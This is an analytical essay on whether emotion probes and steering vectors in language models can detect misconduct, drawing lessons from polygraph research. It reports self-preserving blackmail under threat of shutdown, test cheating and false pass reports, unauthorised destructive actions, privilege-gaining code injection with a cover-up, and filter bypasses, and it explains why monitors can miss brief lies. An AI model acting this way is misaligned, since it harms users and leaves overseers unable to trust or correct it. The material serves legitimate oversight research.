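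Some data also support the polygraph's defenders. In a 1996 study, Honts found that the test was no more accurate in cases confirmed by confession than in cases confirmed by physical evidence or witnesses. Another researcher looked at 215 exonerations involving polygraph tests. Before trial, 23 of these innocent people had failed a test and 44 had passed one, whereas chance would have produced roughly equal numbers.

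This is decent evidence that the polygraph does better than chance, but Iacono's argument doesn't depend on the polygraph being that inaccurate. The Council's example assumes a test that works fairly well and only one of the premises, that failing makes a guilty person more likely to confess. A high confession rate after failed tests doesn't remove the bias, which depends on how that rate compares with the rate after passed tests. The exonerations aren't very reassuring either, since about a third of those 67 innocent people failed. They are an unusual sample, though, because juries had convicted all of them. Honts's 1996 result is more relevant, but it comes from a single study.

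Iacono and Christopher Patrick tried to avoid the problem in a 1991 study with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. They chose cases in which the polygraph test had not led to a confession, then searched police files for confessions that came later. Among suspects whom these later confessions cleared, the test had been right only 57% of the time. They couldn't estimate its accuracy for guilty suspects, because the police had generally stopped investigating once somebody failed. For the same reason, innocent people who clearly failed were less likely to be in the sample, so even 57% could be too high. This is one study of one police force, but it comes much closer than the others to measuring the test's accuracy for innocent people in real cases.

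### The National Research Council's figures

The National Research Council found 194 studies of polygraph accuracy. To qualify for its review, a study had to describe its procedure well enough for others to repeat it, establish the truth independently of the test, include both guilty and innocent people, and have the charts scored blind. Experiments also had to assign people to groups properly. Only 57 met these standards and gave usable numbers.

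Even these 57 studies were mostly not very good. The Council rated each from 1 (best) to 5. Only 18% averaged 2 or better for the soundness of their methods, and only 9% for their relevance to real polygraph testing. The Council also found no field experiments, meaning studies that randomly vary something about real polygraph examinations.

The Council calculated an accuracy index, which is the same as the AUROC, for each group of people tested in the qualifying studies.

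| Type of study | Groups tested | Median accuracy index | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| All laboratory studies | 52 | 0.86 | 0.81 to 0.91 (middle half) |
| Laboratory, comparison question test | 37 | 0.85 | 0.83 to 0.90 (middle half) |
| Laboratory, concealed information test | 13 | 0.88 | 0.85 to 0.96 (middle half) |
| Field studies | 7 | 0.89 | 0.711 to 0.999 (full range) |

The laboratory figures cover 3,099 examinations and the field figures 582. The difference between 0.86 and 0.89 is well within what chance could produce.

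Results varied widely around the medians. Among studies that set the threshold so that about 10% of truthful people failed, the share of liars caught ranged from 43% to 100%. The Council found that sample size, study quality, funding source and date explained little of this variation. Newer studies did not report better accuracy than older ones.

The Council thought that both kinds of study probably overstate the polygraph's accuracy in ordinary police work. It based this judgment partly on experience with medical tests, which seldom perform as well in general use as in their first trials. Developers try a test on clear-cut cases, with expert staff and well-kept equipment. Ordinary clinics then use it on patients with milder disease or several diseases at once. Polygraph experiments likewise use clear-cut lies and unusually well-trained examiners.

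It concluded that tests about a specific incident separate lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection".

It did not extend that conclusion to employee screening, where it described accuracy as "almost certainly lower". All 57 studies tested people about specific incidents, although four also asked screening-style questions after a mock crime. A screening examiner has to ask questions such as "Have you ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person?", and an employee who once chatted carelessly at a conference may not know the truthful answer.

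### The dispute since 2003

In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, Iacono and the psychologist Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed the next 15 years of research and concluded that its quality had changed little. They also rejected polygraph supporters' common claim that the Council's figures imply an accuracy of 90% or more. An accuracy index of 0.90 does not mean that 90% of verdicts are correct. In one of the Council's illustrations, a test with that index catches 80% of liars and wrongly fails 16% of truthful people.

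The critics don't offer an accuracy estimate of their own. Iacono argued in 2001 that nobody could estimate the error rate satisfactorily from the existing studies, because the laboratory studies are unrealistic and the field studies depend on confessions.

*A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) combined 138 datasets containing 11,053 decisions. Fifty-nine of the datasets were too recent for the Council's review. Honts and colleagues included studies that earlier reviewers had considered substandard, to check whether the type of study affected the results. Their main measure was the correlation between the truth and the verdict, with an inconclusive result counted as halfway between "truthful" and "deceptive". The correlation averaged 0.69, which they converted to an AUROC of 0.91. In the 11 studies closest to the median,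 86% of verdicts were correct, excluding inconclusive ones.

Honts and colleagues also addressed the complaint that experiments are unrealistic. The correlation was 0.64 in experiments and 0.76 in field studies, so the test seemed to work better on real suspects. The correlation also rose with motivation, from 0.61 when passing earned nothing, to 0.65 when it earned some reward, to 0.76 when there were real-world consequences. They concluded that, if anything, laboratory studies underestimate the test's accuracy.

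The confession problem makes this hard to accept. The studies with real-world consequences are essentially the field studies, and selecting cases by confession would raise their measured accuracy even if motivation had no effect. Among the experiments, which don't have this bias, the difference between no reward and some reward was small and not statistically significant. Honts and colleagues acknowledge much of the difficulty, calling the methods of the 50 field studies "surprisingly and disturbingly invariant" because almost all of them used confessions to decide who was guilty.

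The exceptions are two studies that used paired testing, in which researchers look for cases where two people contradict each other and exactly one must be lying. If the test is right 80% of the time about each person, and its errors are independent, it will give both people the same verdict in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs. A coin toss would do so in 50%. Researchers can therefore estimate the test's accuracy from how often the two verdicts match, without knowing who lied. The two studies found correlations of 0.72 and 0.80, about as high as those in the confession studies.

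That is probably the best evidence the defenders have, but it depends on the errors being independent. An examiner who has just failed one person may expect the other to pass, and this alone would make the test look more accurate. The method's inventor, Avital Ginton, accused the critics of speculating and misreading the data in *A critical examination of Iacono and Ben‐Shakhar's critique of Ginton's innovative technique* (2020). Ben-Shakhar and Iacono replied in *Fallacies in the estimation of the validity of the Comparison Question Polygraph* (2021).

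This disagreement affects whether a failed test is useful evidence of guilt. Suppose one of three suspects is guilty, so each starts with a 33% chance of guilt. On the figures from Honts and colleagues, a failed test raises that chance to about 70%. People who judge lies without any instrument are right about 54% of the time, and an ordinary person's judgement that the suspect is lying raises the chance only to about 39%. But if the test wrongly fails 43% of innocent people, as the Canadian police study suggests, a failed test is of little use, because it raises the chance of guilt only to about 51% even if the test catches 90% of the guilty.

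The risk to innocent people also depends on how an agency uses the test. Honts and colleagues describe an FBI policy that treats inconclusive results as signs of deception, and cite an estimate by Honts that 83% of innocent people tested under it would face interrogation. Honts and colleagues also found large differences between studies that none of the factors they examined could explain, much as the Council had. An average over such varied studies is a poor guide to the accuracy of any particular examination.

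### Testing recognition instead

The concealed information test avoids part of the problem with fear. Someone who doesn't know which of the examiner's options is true may find all of them alarming, but has no particular reason to react most to the true one. This makes the false options a much better comparison than a question about something else.

The two tests therefore tend to err in different directions. The main worry with the comparison question test is that innocent people will fail it. Iacono considers the test biased against them, and even in the median studies that Honts and colleagues selected, examiners classified guilty people correctly more often than innocent ones. The main worry with the concealed information test is that guilty people will pass because they never noticed the details of the crime or have forgotten them.

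A guilty person who noticed only some of the details could be much harder to catch. Suppose the examiner asks six questions with five options each, and concludes that the person knows the details if the true answer draws the strongest reaction on at least four. An ignorant person has a 20% chance of reacting most strongly to the true answer on each question, and will fail the test only 1.7% of the time. A guilty person who remembers every detail, and has an 80% chance on each question, will fail 90% of the time. If the same person noticed only three of the six details, and has a 20% chance on the other three questions, they will fail just 29% of the time.

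In the Council's laboratory studies, the concealed information test had a slightly higher median accuracy index than the comparison question test (0.88 against 0.85), but the difference was not statistically significant. Laboratory thieves may be unrealistically easy to detect, since they have just been told what to steal and where to find it. Ben-Shakhar and Nahari, in *The External Validity of Studies Examining the Detection of Concealed Knowledge*, call the laboratory results impressive but note that researchers have repeatedly questioned whether they apply to real cases. According to Honts and colleagues, who favour the comparison question test, field data show that many guilty people pass the concealed information test.

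The test also requires details that police have kept secret. If a newspaper has named the weapon, or a detective has mentioned it in an interview, an innocent suspect may recognise it. Japan is the only country that uses the test widely in criminal investigations, with around 5,000 examinations a year. Honts and colleagues calculate that this would cover only 0.6% of the criminal acts Japanese police investigated in 2018.

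### Looking inside the brain

Brain imaging is the closest human counterpart to reading a model's activations. In functional magnetic resonance imaging, a scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen across the brain, and researchers look for patterns that differ between lies and truthful answers. Unlike the polygraph, this method doesn't rely on sweat responses, but researchers must still infer lying from a mental state. A pattern that appears during lying could reflect effort, recall, or following an odd instruction, all of which also occur in truthful people.

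Reviewers have not been very enthusiastic. In *Deception detection with behavioral, autonomic, and neural measures*, Meijer, Verschuere and colleagues criticize the imaging studies for a lack of conceptual clarity and say that the problems "warrant modesty". *Lie Detection*, a review of the whole field, is somewhat more positive. It reports that physiological and neuroscientific methods do better than people who rely on nonverbal cues, but that their accuracy remains well below the legal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt". In 2003, the National Research Council found no alternative, including measures of brain activity, that outperformed the polygraph.

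### Validating a detector

Researchers have to establish the truth about each case independently of the detector. This is often easier with a language model than with a suspect, because they can inspect the code it wrote or the files it changed. But the confession problem can return if people use the detector to decide what to inspect. Suppose a model deceives users in 100 conversations and a probe flags 50 of them. Reviewers read the flagged conversations and recognise the deception in 45, while user complaints reveal another 5 among the conversations the probe missed. The probe caught 45 of the 50 known cases, so its sensitivity appears to be 90% when it is actually 50%. To estimate how many cases the probe missed, reviewers would also need to read a random sample of unflagged conversations, preferably without seeing its scores.

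The test cases should also give the subject a realistic reason to deceive. A model that lies because a researcher told it to is much like a volunteer who steals $20 because an experimenter asked. A detector that works on such lies may not work when the model has its own reason to hide something. The National Research Council suggested having trained actors pose as applicants for sensitive jobs in real polygraph programs, so that researchers would know the truth while the examiners treated the test as genuine.

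Researchers should then test the detector on subjects unlike those used to build it. For a probe, that means other models, tasks and kinds of deception, with the layer and threshold fixed in advance. They should report the results separately, because an average would hide the kind of variation the Council found. The polygraph caught 43% of liars in one study and all of them in another, at a similar false positive rate.

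A useful study would also test whether the chart improves examiners' judgments. The Council proposed showing some examiners a chart from a different person, who was listening to the same questions in another room. If those examiners judged the examinee as accurately as those who saw the real chart, they must have been relying on the interview or the case file. Researchers could test an emotion probe the same way, by giving some reviewers the scores from an unrelated conversation and seeing whether they catch fewer deceptions than reviewers with the real scores.

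## Experiments that raise or lower emotion vectors

Researchers can raise or lower an emotion vector inside a model and see whether its behaviour changes. Polygraph researchers have no equivalent, since nobody can give a suspect a measured dose of fear. The method is called steering, and it means adding a multiple of the vector to the model's activations, or subtracting one:

h′ = h + α L v̂

Here h is the model's activations at one token, v̂ is the emotion vector scaled to length 1, L is the typical length of activations at that layer, and α is the steering strength. At α = 0.25, the added vector is a quarter as long as typical activations. A negative α suppresses the emotion.

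Sofroniew and colleagues first tested steering on ordinary preferences. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They then steered with an emotion vector while the model read the descriptions of half the activities. "Blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering closely tracked the correlation between each vector's reading and the model's preferences before steering (r = 0.85). An emotion probe's reading is therefore a good guide to how its vector affects ordinary preferences, but the results for misconduct are less clear.

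### Blackmail and impossible coding tasks

In the blackmail experiment, an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as a company's email assistant. It learned from emails that it faced shutdown and that the executive responsible was having an affair. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*, a news report on the research, gives a blackmail rate of 22% without steering. The "desperate" reading spiked while the model considered its options and chose blackmail, then fell back once it returned to ordinary emails. The released version rarely behaves this way.

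*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that strengthening the "desperate" vector raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%. Goldenberg and Gross give the same figures but attribute the rise to strengthening "desperate" and suppressing "calm" together. They add that steering in the opposite direction reduced blackmail to 0%. The Decoder treats these as separate interventions, reporting that blackmail increased when the researchers strengthened "desperate" and decreased when they strengthened "calm".

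Even within this one task, the effect of the "angry" vector depended on how much it was raised. A moderate increase led to more blackmail, but with a large increase the model told the whole company about the affair instead.

The coding experiment used tasks like the one with the lists of numbers, where the model could pass the tests only by cheating. The "desperate" reading rose as the model's attempts failed. Strengthening "desperate" made the model cheat more often, while strengthening "calm" made it cheat less often. Jhaveri and colleagues summarise the effect of "desperate" as a rise in cheating from 5% to 70%, but they don't make clear whether 5% is the rate without steering or with "desperate" suppressed.

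Cheating didn't always come with visible distress. When the researchers suppressed the "calm" vector, the model's text contained outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and, in the blackmail experiment, "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." When they strengthened the "desperate" vector, the model cheated just as often, but in some runs its reasoning was methodical and calm, so someone reading only the text would have seen no sign of emotion.

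This result is one of the better arguments for reading activations as well as text, but it is weaker than it looks because the researchers raised the "desperate" vector themselves. It shows that a model can write calmly while its "desperate" reading is high, but not how often that happens without steering.

Jhaveri and colleagues conclude more broadly that an explanation in terms of goals can't be complete. They argue that if a model blackmails someone to avoid being shut down, its behaviour should depend on its goals and its understanding of the situation, and that steering with "desperate" changes neither. But steering towards "desperate" might change the model's understanding by making it treat its situation as having fewer ways out, which is roughly what Peiris's situational explanation would predict.

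They also tested whether a similar state could arise without steering. When they rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers, it expressed more frustration and opened an answer key 38 percentage points more often. They call these results preliminary. Rejection also gives the model a reason to look at the answer key whether or not it is frustrated, because its own answers aren't being accepted.

### The same experiment in open models

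Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues steered three open models and compared "desperate" with several other directions, which helps to show how specific the effect is. On one impossible coding task, Qwen3.6-27B cheated in 97% of runs without steering. At a dose of −0.25, the results were:

| Direction subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Random direction | No change |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
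| Task impossibility | 80% |
| "Desperate" | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

Subtracting the "desperate" vector reduced cheating by 33 percentage points, but subtracting nostalgia, which has no obvious connection to failing tests, also reduced it by 14 points. Desperation clearly has some influence, though some of the 33-point drop may have little to do with it. On another task, where Qwen cheated in 41% of unsteered runs, adding "desperate" raised the rate to 83% and adding task badness raised it to 87%.

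Steering task badness at these moderate strengths changed how long Qwen kept trying honest fixes, but not whether it recognised that the tests were impossible. Runs that cheated typically made their first forbidden edit at turn 45 without steering and at turn 62 with task badness suppressed.

Suppressing "desperate" more strongly, at a dose of −0.5, reduced cheating to 0% but created a worse problem. In 13 of 20 runs, Qwen repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even immediately after output saying that it had failed. The suppression also interfered with the model's recognition of failure. The false reports look more like misperception than deception, but a user would presumably not consider them an improvement in honesty. Ordinary benchmarks barely detected the problem.

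The effect of "desperate" was less consistent in the other models. In Gemma-4-31B, a small negative dose did not reduce cheating on an impossible coding task, but doubling the dose cut it from 42% to 28%. On a business assignment where cheating meant copying a competitor's work, the model cheated in 35 of 100 unsteered runs and 37 of 100 runs with "desperate" suppressed. The instructions didn't clearly forbid opening the competitor's file, so the model may not have treated this as cheating.

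In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting the "desperate" vector reduced cheating from 18.7% to 10.9% on a task with a forbidden function that returned the answer. But one of two random directions, at twice the strength, reduced it to 1 run in 146, apparently because the model reasoned for much longer and solved more problems honestly. Without random directions for comparison, a drop like this could easily be mistaken for the effect of an emotion.

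### Destructive actions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes experiments in which the emotional pattern was reversed. The researchers collected transcripts from employees' use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which the model had done something destructive without proper authorisation. For example, it had deleted files the user hadn't asked it to delete, overwritten another developer's work, or changed a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question.

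They cut each transcript just before the destructive action and had an early version of Mythos Preview continue from there many times. This is a good design for studying rare behaviour, because every run starts at a point where the model is known to have gone wrong. For the same reason, the resulting rates don't measure how often the model does such things in ordinary use.

Steering with the "peaceful" and "relaxed" vectors made destructive actions more common, while steering with vectors for frustration, paranoia, and careful personality traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" made them less common. Anthropic reported the difference between adding and subtracting each vector, so it's unclear how much of each effect came from strengthening the emotion rather than suppressing its opposite.

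This seems to be because the negative emotions made the model stop and think. Frustration and paranoia increased how often it wrote out its reasoning before acting, and the researchers generally found that such reasoning reduced destructive actions, apparently by drawing the model's attention to the risks. "Peaceful" and "relaxed" reduced the reasoning. Anthropic called the result "somewhat unexpected" and compared it to how people in a bad mood tend to ruminate and feel less able to act.

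*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar effect in the small model Qwen3-8B. The researchers built a direction for being on the right track, using conversations in which a model guesses a hidden rule and receives +1 or −1 as feedback. Steering towards "on the right track" during competition maths problems made the model double back less often, and steering the other way made it reconsider more. The direction isn't an emotion vector, but the result supports the idea that a model checks itself less when its internal state represents things as going well.

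Being on the right track may not be the opposite of task badness. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues rebuilt the other team's direction in Qwen3.6-27B, it was almost exactly perpendicular to their own, perhaps because the two teams used such different material to construct them.

Transcripts without steering showed the same emotional pattern as the steering experiments. Anthropic compared the turns before a destructive action with the turns before a harmless continuation in otherwise similar transcripts. On average, readings for positive emotions were higher before the destructive actions, while readings for negative emotions and careful traits were lower. A monitor for desperation, frustration or fear would therefore tend to raise fewer alarms before the destructive actions than before the harmless continuations.

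An alarm for calm might not work either. All the harmless continuations in this comparison began with the model reasoning, so the readings may reflect whether the model is about to act or reason, rather than whether its action is destructive. A model that calmly runs an ordinary, authorised command might have much the same readings as one that calmly deletes the wrong files. To find out, researchers would need to include harmless actions taken without reasoning.

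### A feature for risky code

The effect of steering can also reverse within a single task. Mythos Preview has a sparse autoencoder feature that Anthropic labels "unsafe and risky code", which was active during a session in which the model searched for credentials it hadn't been given. Strongly amplifying the feature suppressed this search, usually because the model stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and refused to continue.

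Suppressing the feature also reduced the search, but in a different way. The model no longer considered looking for credentials in forbidden places and continued the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the misconduct more common, but stronger amplification made it less common.

Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the idea of a forbidden action and its wrongness. A small amount brings the action to mind, while a large amount triggers a refusal. The ten emotion vectors closest to the feature all represent unpleasant, intense emotions, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. A high reading on a monitor could therefore come from a model that is about to break a rule or from one that is about to refuse.

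### How the effect changes with the task

*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a small independent experiment, found that the same emotions had opposite effects in similar tasks. In one task, Gemma-2-2B was given a last attempt at a coding problem after seven failures, under threat of shutdown. The model could cheat by changing a setting to mark its solution as having already passed the tests. Steering with "calm" and "confident" together raised cheating from 26% to 44%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 4%.

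The same combination, "calm and confident", had the opposite effect when the researcher changed the method of cheating. Steering reduced cheating from 46% to 8% when the model could copy an answer from a file, and from 56% to 43% when it could send a false result to a checking service.

These results deserve limited weight. Gemma-2-2B is a very small model, and each rate comes from only 50 runs. The rise from 26% to 44% has a 95% margin of error of about 18 percentage points, as large as the rise itself. The researcher had AI models judge which responses counted as cheating, and two of these judges agreed only moderately. An earlier run with different prompts and vectors gave 28% instead of 44%. Steering with "calm" alone gave 22%, which is odd because the vectors for "calm" and "confident" were nearly parallel. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the researcher's post about the work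 under its rule against writing done with a language model's help.

The larger experiments alone show that the direction of the effect varies. The table also includes a result on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from Williams's summary of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 research.

| Misconduct | Model | Vector strengthened | Effect on misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "Desperate" | More (22% to 72%) |
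| Blackmail | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "Calm" | Less |
| Cheating on impossible code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "Desperate" | More (5% to 70%) |
| Cheating on impossible code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "Calm" | Less |
| Cheating on impossible code | Qwen3.6-27B | "Desperate" | More (41% to 83%) |
| Sycophancy | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "Loving" | More |
| Destructive actions | Claude Mythos Preview | "Peaceful", "relaxed" | More |
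| Destructive actions | Claude Mythos Preview | Frustration, paranoia | Less |
| Changing a setting to fake a pass | Gemma-2-2B | "Calm" and "confident" | More (26% to 44%) |
| Copying a stored answer | Gemma-2-2B | "Calm" and "confident" | Less (46% to 8%) |
| Sending a false result | Gemma-2-2B | "Calm" and "confident" | Less (56% to 43%) |

We can't be sure that the task alone explains the reversal between Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, because the models also differ. The task could plausibly explain it, though, since more deliberation helps when the danger is a careless command but could just as easily lead the model to a dishonest solution when no honest one exists.

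No single emotion vector represents "about to misbehave". An operator could set one alarm for unusually high desperation and another for unusually high calm. But if each goes off in 5% of honest sessions, and rarely in the same ones, together they will flag nearly 10% of honest sessions. Adding alarms for affection, anger and excitement would raise that share further.

### Why a cause can be a poor warning sign

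Steering experiments can show that changing an emotion vector causes misconduct, but not how well a monitor could detect misconduct by reading that vector. Researchers set the vector's level in these experiments, whereas a monitor measures the level that arises during normal use. A cause of misconduct can be a poor warning sign of it, just as tiredness causes car crashes even though most tired drivers don't crash.

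One reason is that the steering was much larger than the natural change. In the ten turns before Qwen cheated, its task badness reading rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the typical length of its activations. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues note that this rise was about a tenth of their 25% steering dose. They think natural changes in this direction probably account for only part of the cheating that happens without steering.

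A rough calculation shows how much difference this could make. On the task where Qwen cheated in 41% of runs, a dose of 12.5% raised the rate to 75%, which multiplies the odds of cheating by about 4.3. If the effect on the odds builds up evenly with the dose, a natural rise of 2.3% would multiply them by

4.3^(2.3 / 12.5) ≈ 1.3

and raise the cheating rate from 41% to only about 48%. The true effect could be larger, because the researchers steered at one layer and a natural state may involve many.

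The other reason is that misconduct has many causes, and most sessions with a high reading may be honest. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 hard tasks and its "desperate" reading is naturally high on 200 of them. Suppose also that desperation really does triple the risk of cheating, from 5% to 15%:

| | Cheating | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reading | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Normal reading | 40 | 760 | 800 |
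| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

If a monitor flags every high reading, 170 of its 200 flags will be false alarms, and it will miss 40 of the 70 cheating runs. Strong steering might still raise the same model's cheating rate to 70%, but the operator could infer very little about these flags from that figure. If natural desperation had as large an effect as strong steering, the model would cheat on 140 of the 200 tasks with high readings, and the monitor would catch 140 of 180 cheating runs. The monitor's value therefore depends mainly on how often the model cheats when readings are naturally high, which has to be measured without steering.

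Steering with a vector can change a model's behavior even if the vector's reading is a poor warning of that behavior. According to Jhaveri and colleagues, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found a "pain" direction in language models. Steering with it raised harmful choices from at most 4% to between 25% and 75%. But when the researchers raised the pain reading only through the conversation, the model never chose the harmful option. An alarm based on that reading would have produced only false positives in those conversations.

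A reading can also help predict cheating even if changing it has little or no effect on cheating. For instance, repeated failure might raise a model's task badness reading and separately make the model more likely to cheat. In what may be an example of this, the Gemma-2-2B researcher found that a probe trained on the model's responses separated cheating responses from honest ones within a given test condition, but subtracting the probe's direction did not consistently reduce cheating.

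That experiment also shows that a probe can easily seem more accurate than it is. Other probes, which read the activations before the model began its answer, predicted cheating with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 when the training and test data came from the same conditions. When the researcher tested them on a condition left out of training, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing. The probes had mostly learned to recognise the conditions in which the model often cheated.

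## Emotion readings in recorded cases of AI misbehaviour

Anthropic has also published accounts of individual sessions in which Claude failed at a task, broke a rule or hid something, along with readings from inside the model. Nobody was steering the model, so the readings are closer to what a monitor would record in practice. The most detailed accounts are in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

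### Distress without deceit

In one session, the model was asked to prove an algebraic inequality that has no proof. It noticed early on that the problem was underspecified, but tried anyway. Its "desperate" reading climbed as the attempts failed, and stayed high while it said it was giving up and then carried on, writing "ugh" and "I'm stuck". The reading fell when the model settled for a trivial version of the problem, with the free variables set to zero. It reworked this version 56 times, and the "desperate" reading spiked again when it briefly doubted that the approach would work. Towards the end, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose as the model confidently presented an incorrect final proof.

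Peaks in the emotion readings would have given an operator plenty of warning that something was going badly, but the readings at the final answer showed high satisfaction. Anthropic calls the proof incorrect, not deceitful, and the error may have been an honest one. If the model deliberately left out that it had solved only the trivial case, however, the high satisfaction would have falsely reassured an operator who checked only the final answer.

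In another session, the model had a simple question to answer, but the command-line tool it needed returned no output. The "frustrated" reading peaked early, as the first dozen commands failed, while "desperate" rose gradually over 847 attempts. The model tried writing its output as file names, opening network ports and hiding data in DNS queries, the lookups that turn web names into addresses. "Sorry" rose at the end, as the model repeatedly redrafted an apology for having no answer.

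The model didn't deceive anyone, and it ended by admitting failure, as an honest model should, though a security team might still want to know that it tried to pass data through DNS queries. The probe also revealed little that wasn't already in the text, since the model had written code comments such as "# This is getting desperate".

The third example is a fault that Anthropic calls answer thrashing. The model writes a different word or number from the one it was going to write, detects the mistake, and repeatedly fails to correct it. Averaged over 40 examples, readings for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" jumped when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high during the thrashing, and returned to normal when it recovered. Readings for "safe", "content" and "calm" followed the opposite pattern. Anthropic estimates that this happened in about 0.01% of training transcripts and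 expects to see little of it in ordinary use.

A model that is struggling to produce the right word is doing nearly the opposite of lying. On a chart, though, this case would look like successful lie detection, because the emotion reading rises with the false statement and falls with the correction.

Anthropic later caused something similar by accident in Claude Mythos 5. Early prototypes of a safeguard against using the model to develop rival AI systems interfered with its capabilities while it was running. Anthropic reports that this led to repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress, which the company then tracked partly with internal distress probes. The launched version did not increase apparent distress. An operator who treated distress as a sign of deception could have investigated the model for deception when the operator's own safeguard was causing the distress.

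### Guilt over emptied files

Guilt seems a more promising warning sign than desperation, because people usually feel guilty about something they have done wrong. In one of Mythos Preview's training sessions, the model needed to delete some files but had no deletion tool because of a bug. It emptied the files instead, and a sparse autoencoder feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active while it was considering this plan.

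The model's solution was valid, and Anthropic does not report that it hid anything. Nobody had forbidden it to empty the files, since the tool was missing by mistake. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the act might teach the model to ignore restrictions elsewhere, because the model seemed to represent the act as wrong. The feature was useful for finding that problem, but it was a false alarm as evidence of deceit. The earlier steering results suggest that features with a guilty connotation can also come before a refusal.

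### Two cover-ups

The same system card describes two sessions in which early versions of Mythos Preview concealed what they had done. Anthropic had not seen this behaviour in the final version. In one session, the model needed to edit files it had no permission to change. After a long search, it found that it could inject code into a configuration file, where the code would run with privileges the model wasn't supposed to have. The model described the method as "sneaky".

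The model made the code disable itself after running and added a comment explaining that this would keep later file comparisons clean. That reason is technically plausible, but features for strategic manipulation were active during the clean-up, and a feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active when the model wrote the line that triggered the exploit.

Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a model trained to turn the activations at a single token into a short text description. These descriptions can contain invented details, so Anthropic trusts ideas more when they recur across several tokens. One description of the clean-up was "cleanup to avoid detection". While the model was working out the exploit, the descriptions conveyed growing excitement, with phrases such as "OH WAIT - even better!"

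Those phrases are the closest thing to an emotion reading that Anthropic reports for either cover-up, and they suggest excitement rather than distress. If the emotion vectors had also indicated excitement, an alarm for desperation would not have gone off. An alarm for arousal might have worked better, since excitement and fear are both intense, but researchers have found arousal harder to locate reliably in language models than valence.

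In the other session, the answer to the task was in database records that the model had been told not to read. It found the answer by accident when a query it wrote to fix a different problem returned more than the model intended. The model submitted the leaked number without saying where it came from. It also widened the confidence interval around it, reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

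The features separated the accident from the cover-up quite well. No worrying feature was active when the model wrote the query. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active while the model chose the interval. An emotion probe would have to match this timing to be equally useful. In this case, though, reading the model's reasoning would have been enough to catch the cover-up.

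An emotion monitor could also miss a cover-up because of how it averages its readings. Anthropic's curves for the inequality and the broken tool are averages over 500 and 2,000 tokens. This suits a state that builds up over hundreds of attempts, but not a brief lie. If the "desperate" reading is four standard deviations above average for one 25-token sentence and average everywhere else, a 500-token average rises by only

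4 × 25 / 500 = 0.2 standard deviations

and a 2,000-token average rises by 0.05. Shorter averages would catch the sentence, but they would also pick up more of the ordinary fluctuation from word to word.

Concealment features can also be active when nothing is being concealed. In a different session, a safety classifier stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script. The model agreed with the classifier, but then left a place in the script for the flag and wrote a comment telling the user to add it at launch. Features for evasion and secrecy were active while it wrote the comment, even though the comment was open about the workaround. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. The features had detected an attempt to get round a rule, which is useful to know about, but the model hadn't hidden the attempt.

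### Boredom, anxiety and resignation

Anthropic ran emotion probes on transcripts from the training of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released in June 2026, and investigated some of the highest scores. It interpreted those scores with a natural language autoencoder, a newer tool that describes activations in words but can produce false details.

A "feeling bored" probe unexpectedly flagged a coding session in which the project's history contained the finished reference solution. The task did not forbid the model from looking at the solution. The model looked at it, and justified a choice that matched it by calling the choice ordinary good engineering. Its final report mentioned neither the solution nor the project history. At the point where the model gave its justification, the autoencoder's description included "reasoning that must appear as 'good engineering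 practice'".

This is the closest example in either system card of an emotion probe catching deceit, though the deceit was an omission and the emotion was boredom. Bored people do cut corners, but it's about as easy to explain afterwards why a desperate, excited or relaxed model would cheat, so such explanations give an operator little help in choosing beforehand which emotions to monitor.

Other sessions with high probe scores contained less suspicious behaviour. A "feeling anxious" probe flagged a session with a writer who was furious about drafting errors and said they wanted to shake the model. In its visible reasoning, the model accepted the complaints as fair, while the autoencoder's descriptions called the user manipulative and abusive. A "feeling resigned" probe flagged a very long session spent making code run faster. The model never mentioned tiredness, but the descriptions at the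 points where it decided to wind down included "I'm tired, risk of errors increases".

In both sessions, what the model wrote differed from what its activations suggested. A strict definition might count this as concealment, but people wouldn't usually call a shop assistant a liar for staying polite to an abusive customer. A monitor that flagged every such difference would mostly flag ordinary politeness.

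Anthropic gives no emotion readings for the two clearest examples of knowing misconduct in the same system card. In one, someone asked about an image that was missing from the conversation, and the model described it in detail anyway. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly referred to the answer as a fabrication. In the other, the model had instructions not to access the internet directly. It said it was just checking whether the network was reachable, but it split a web address into fragments to get past a filter. The descriptions at those fragments included "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter".

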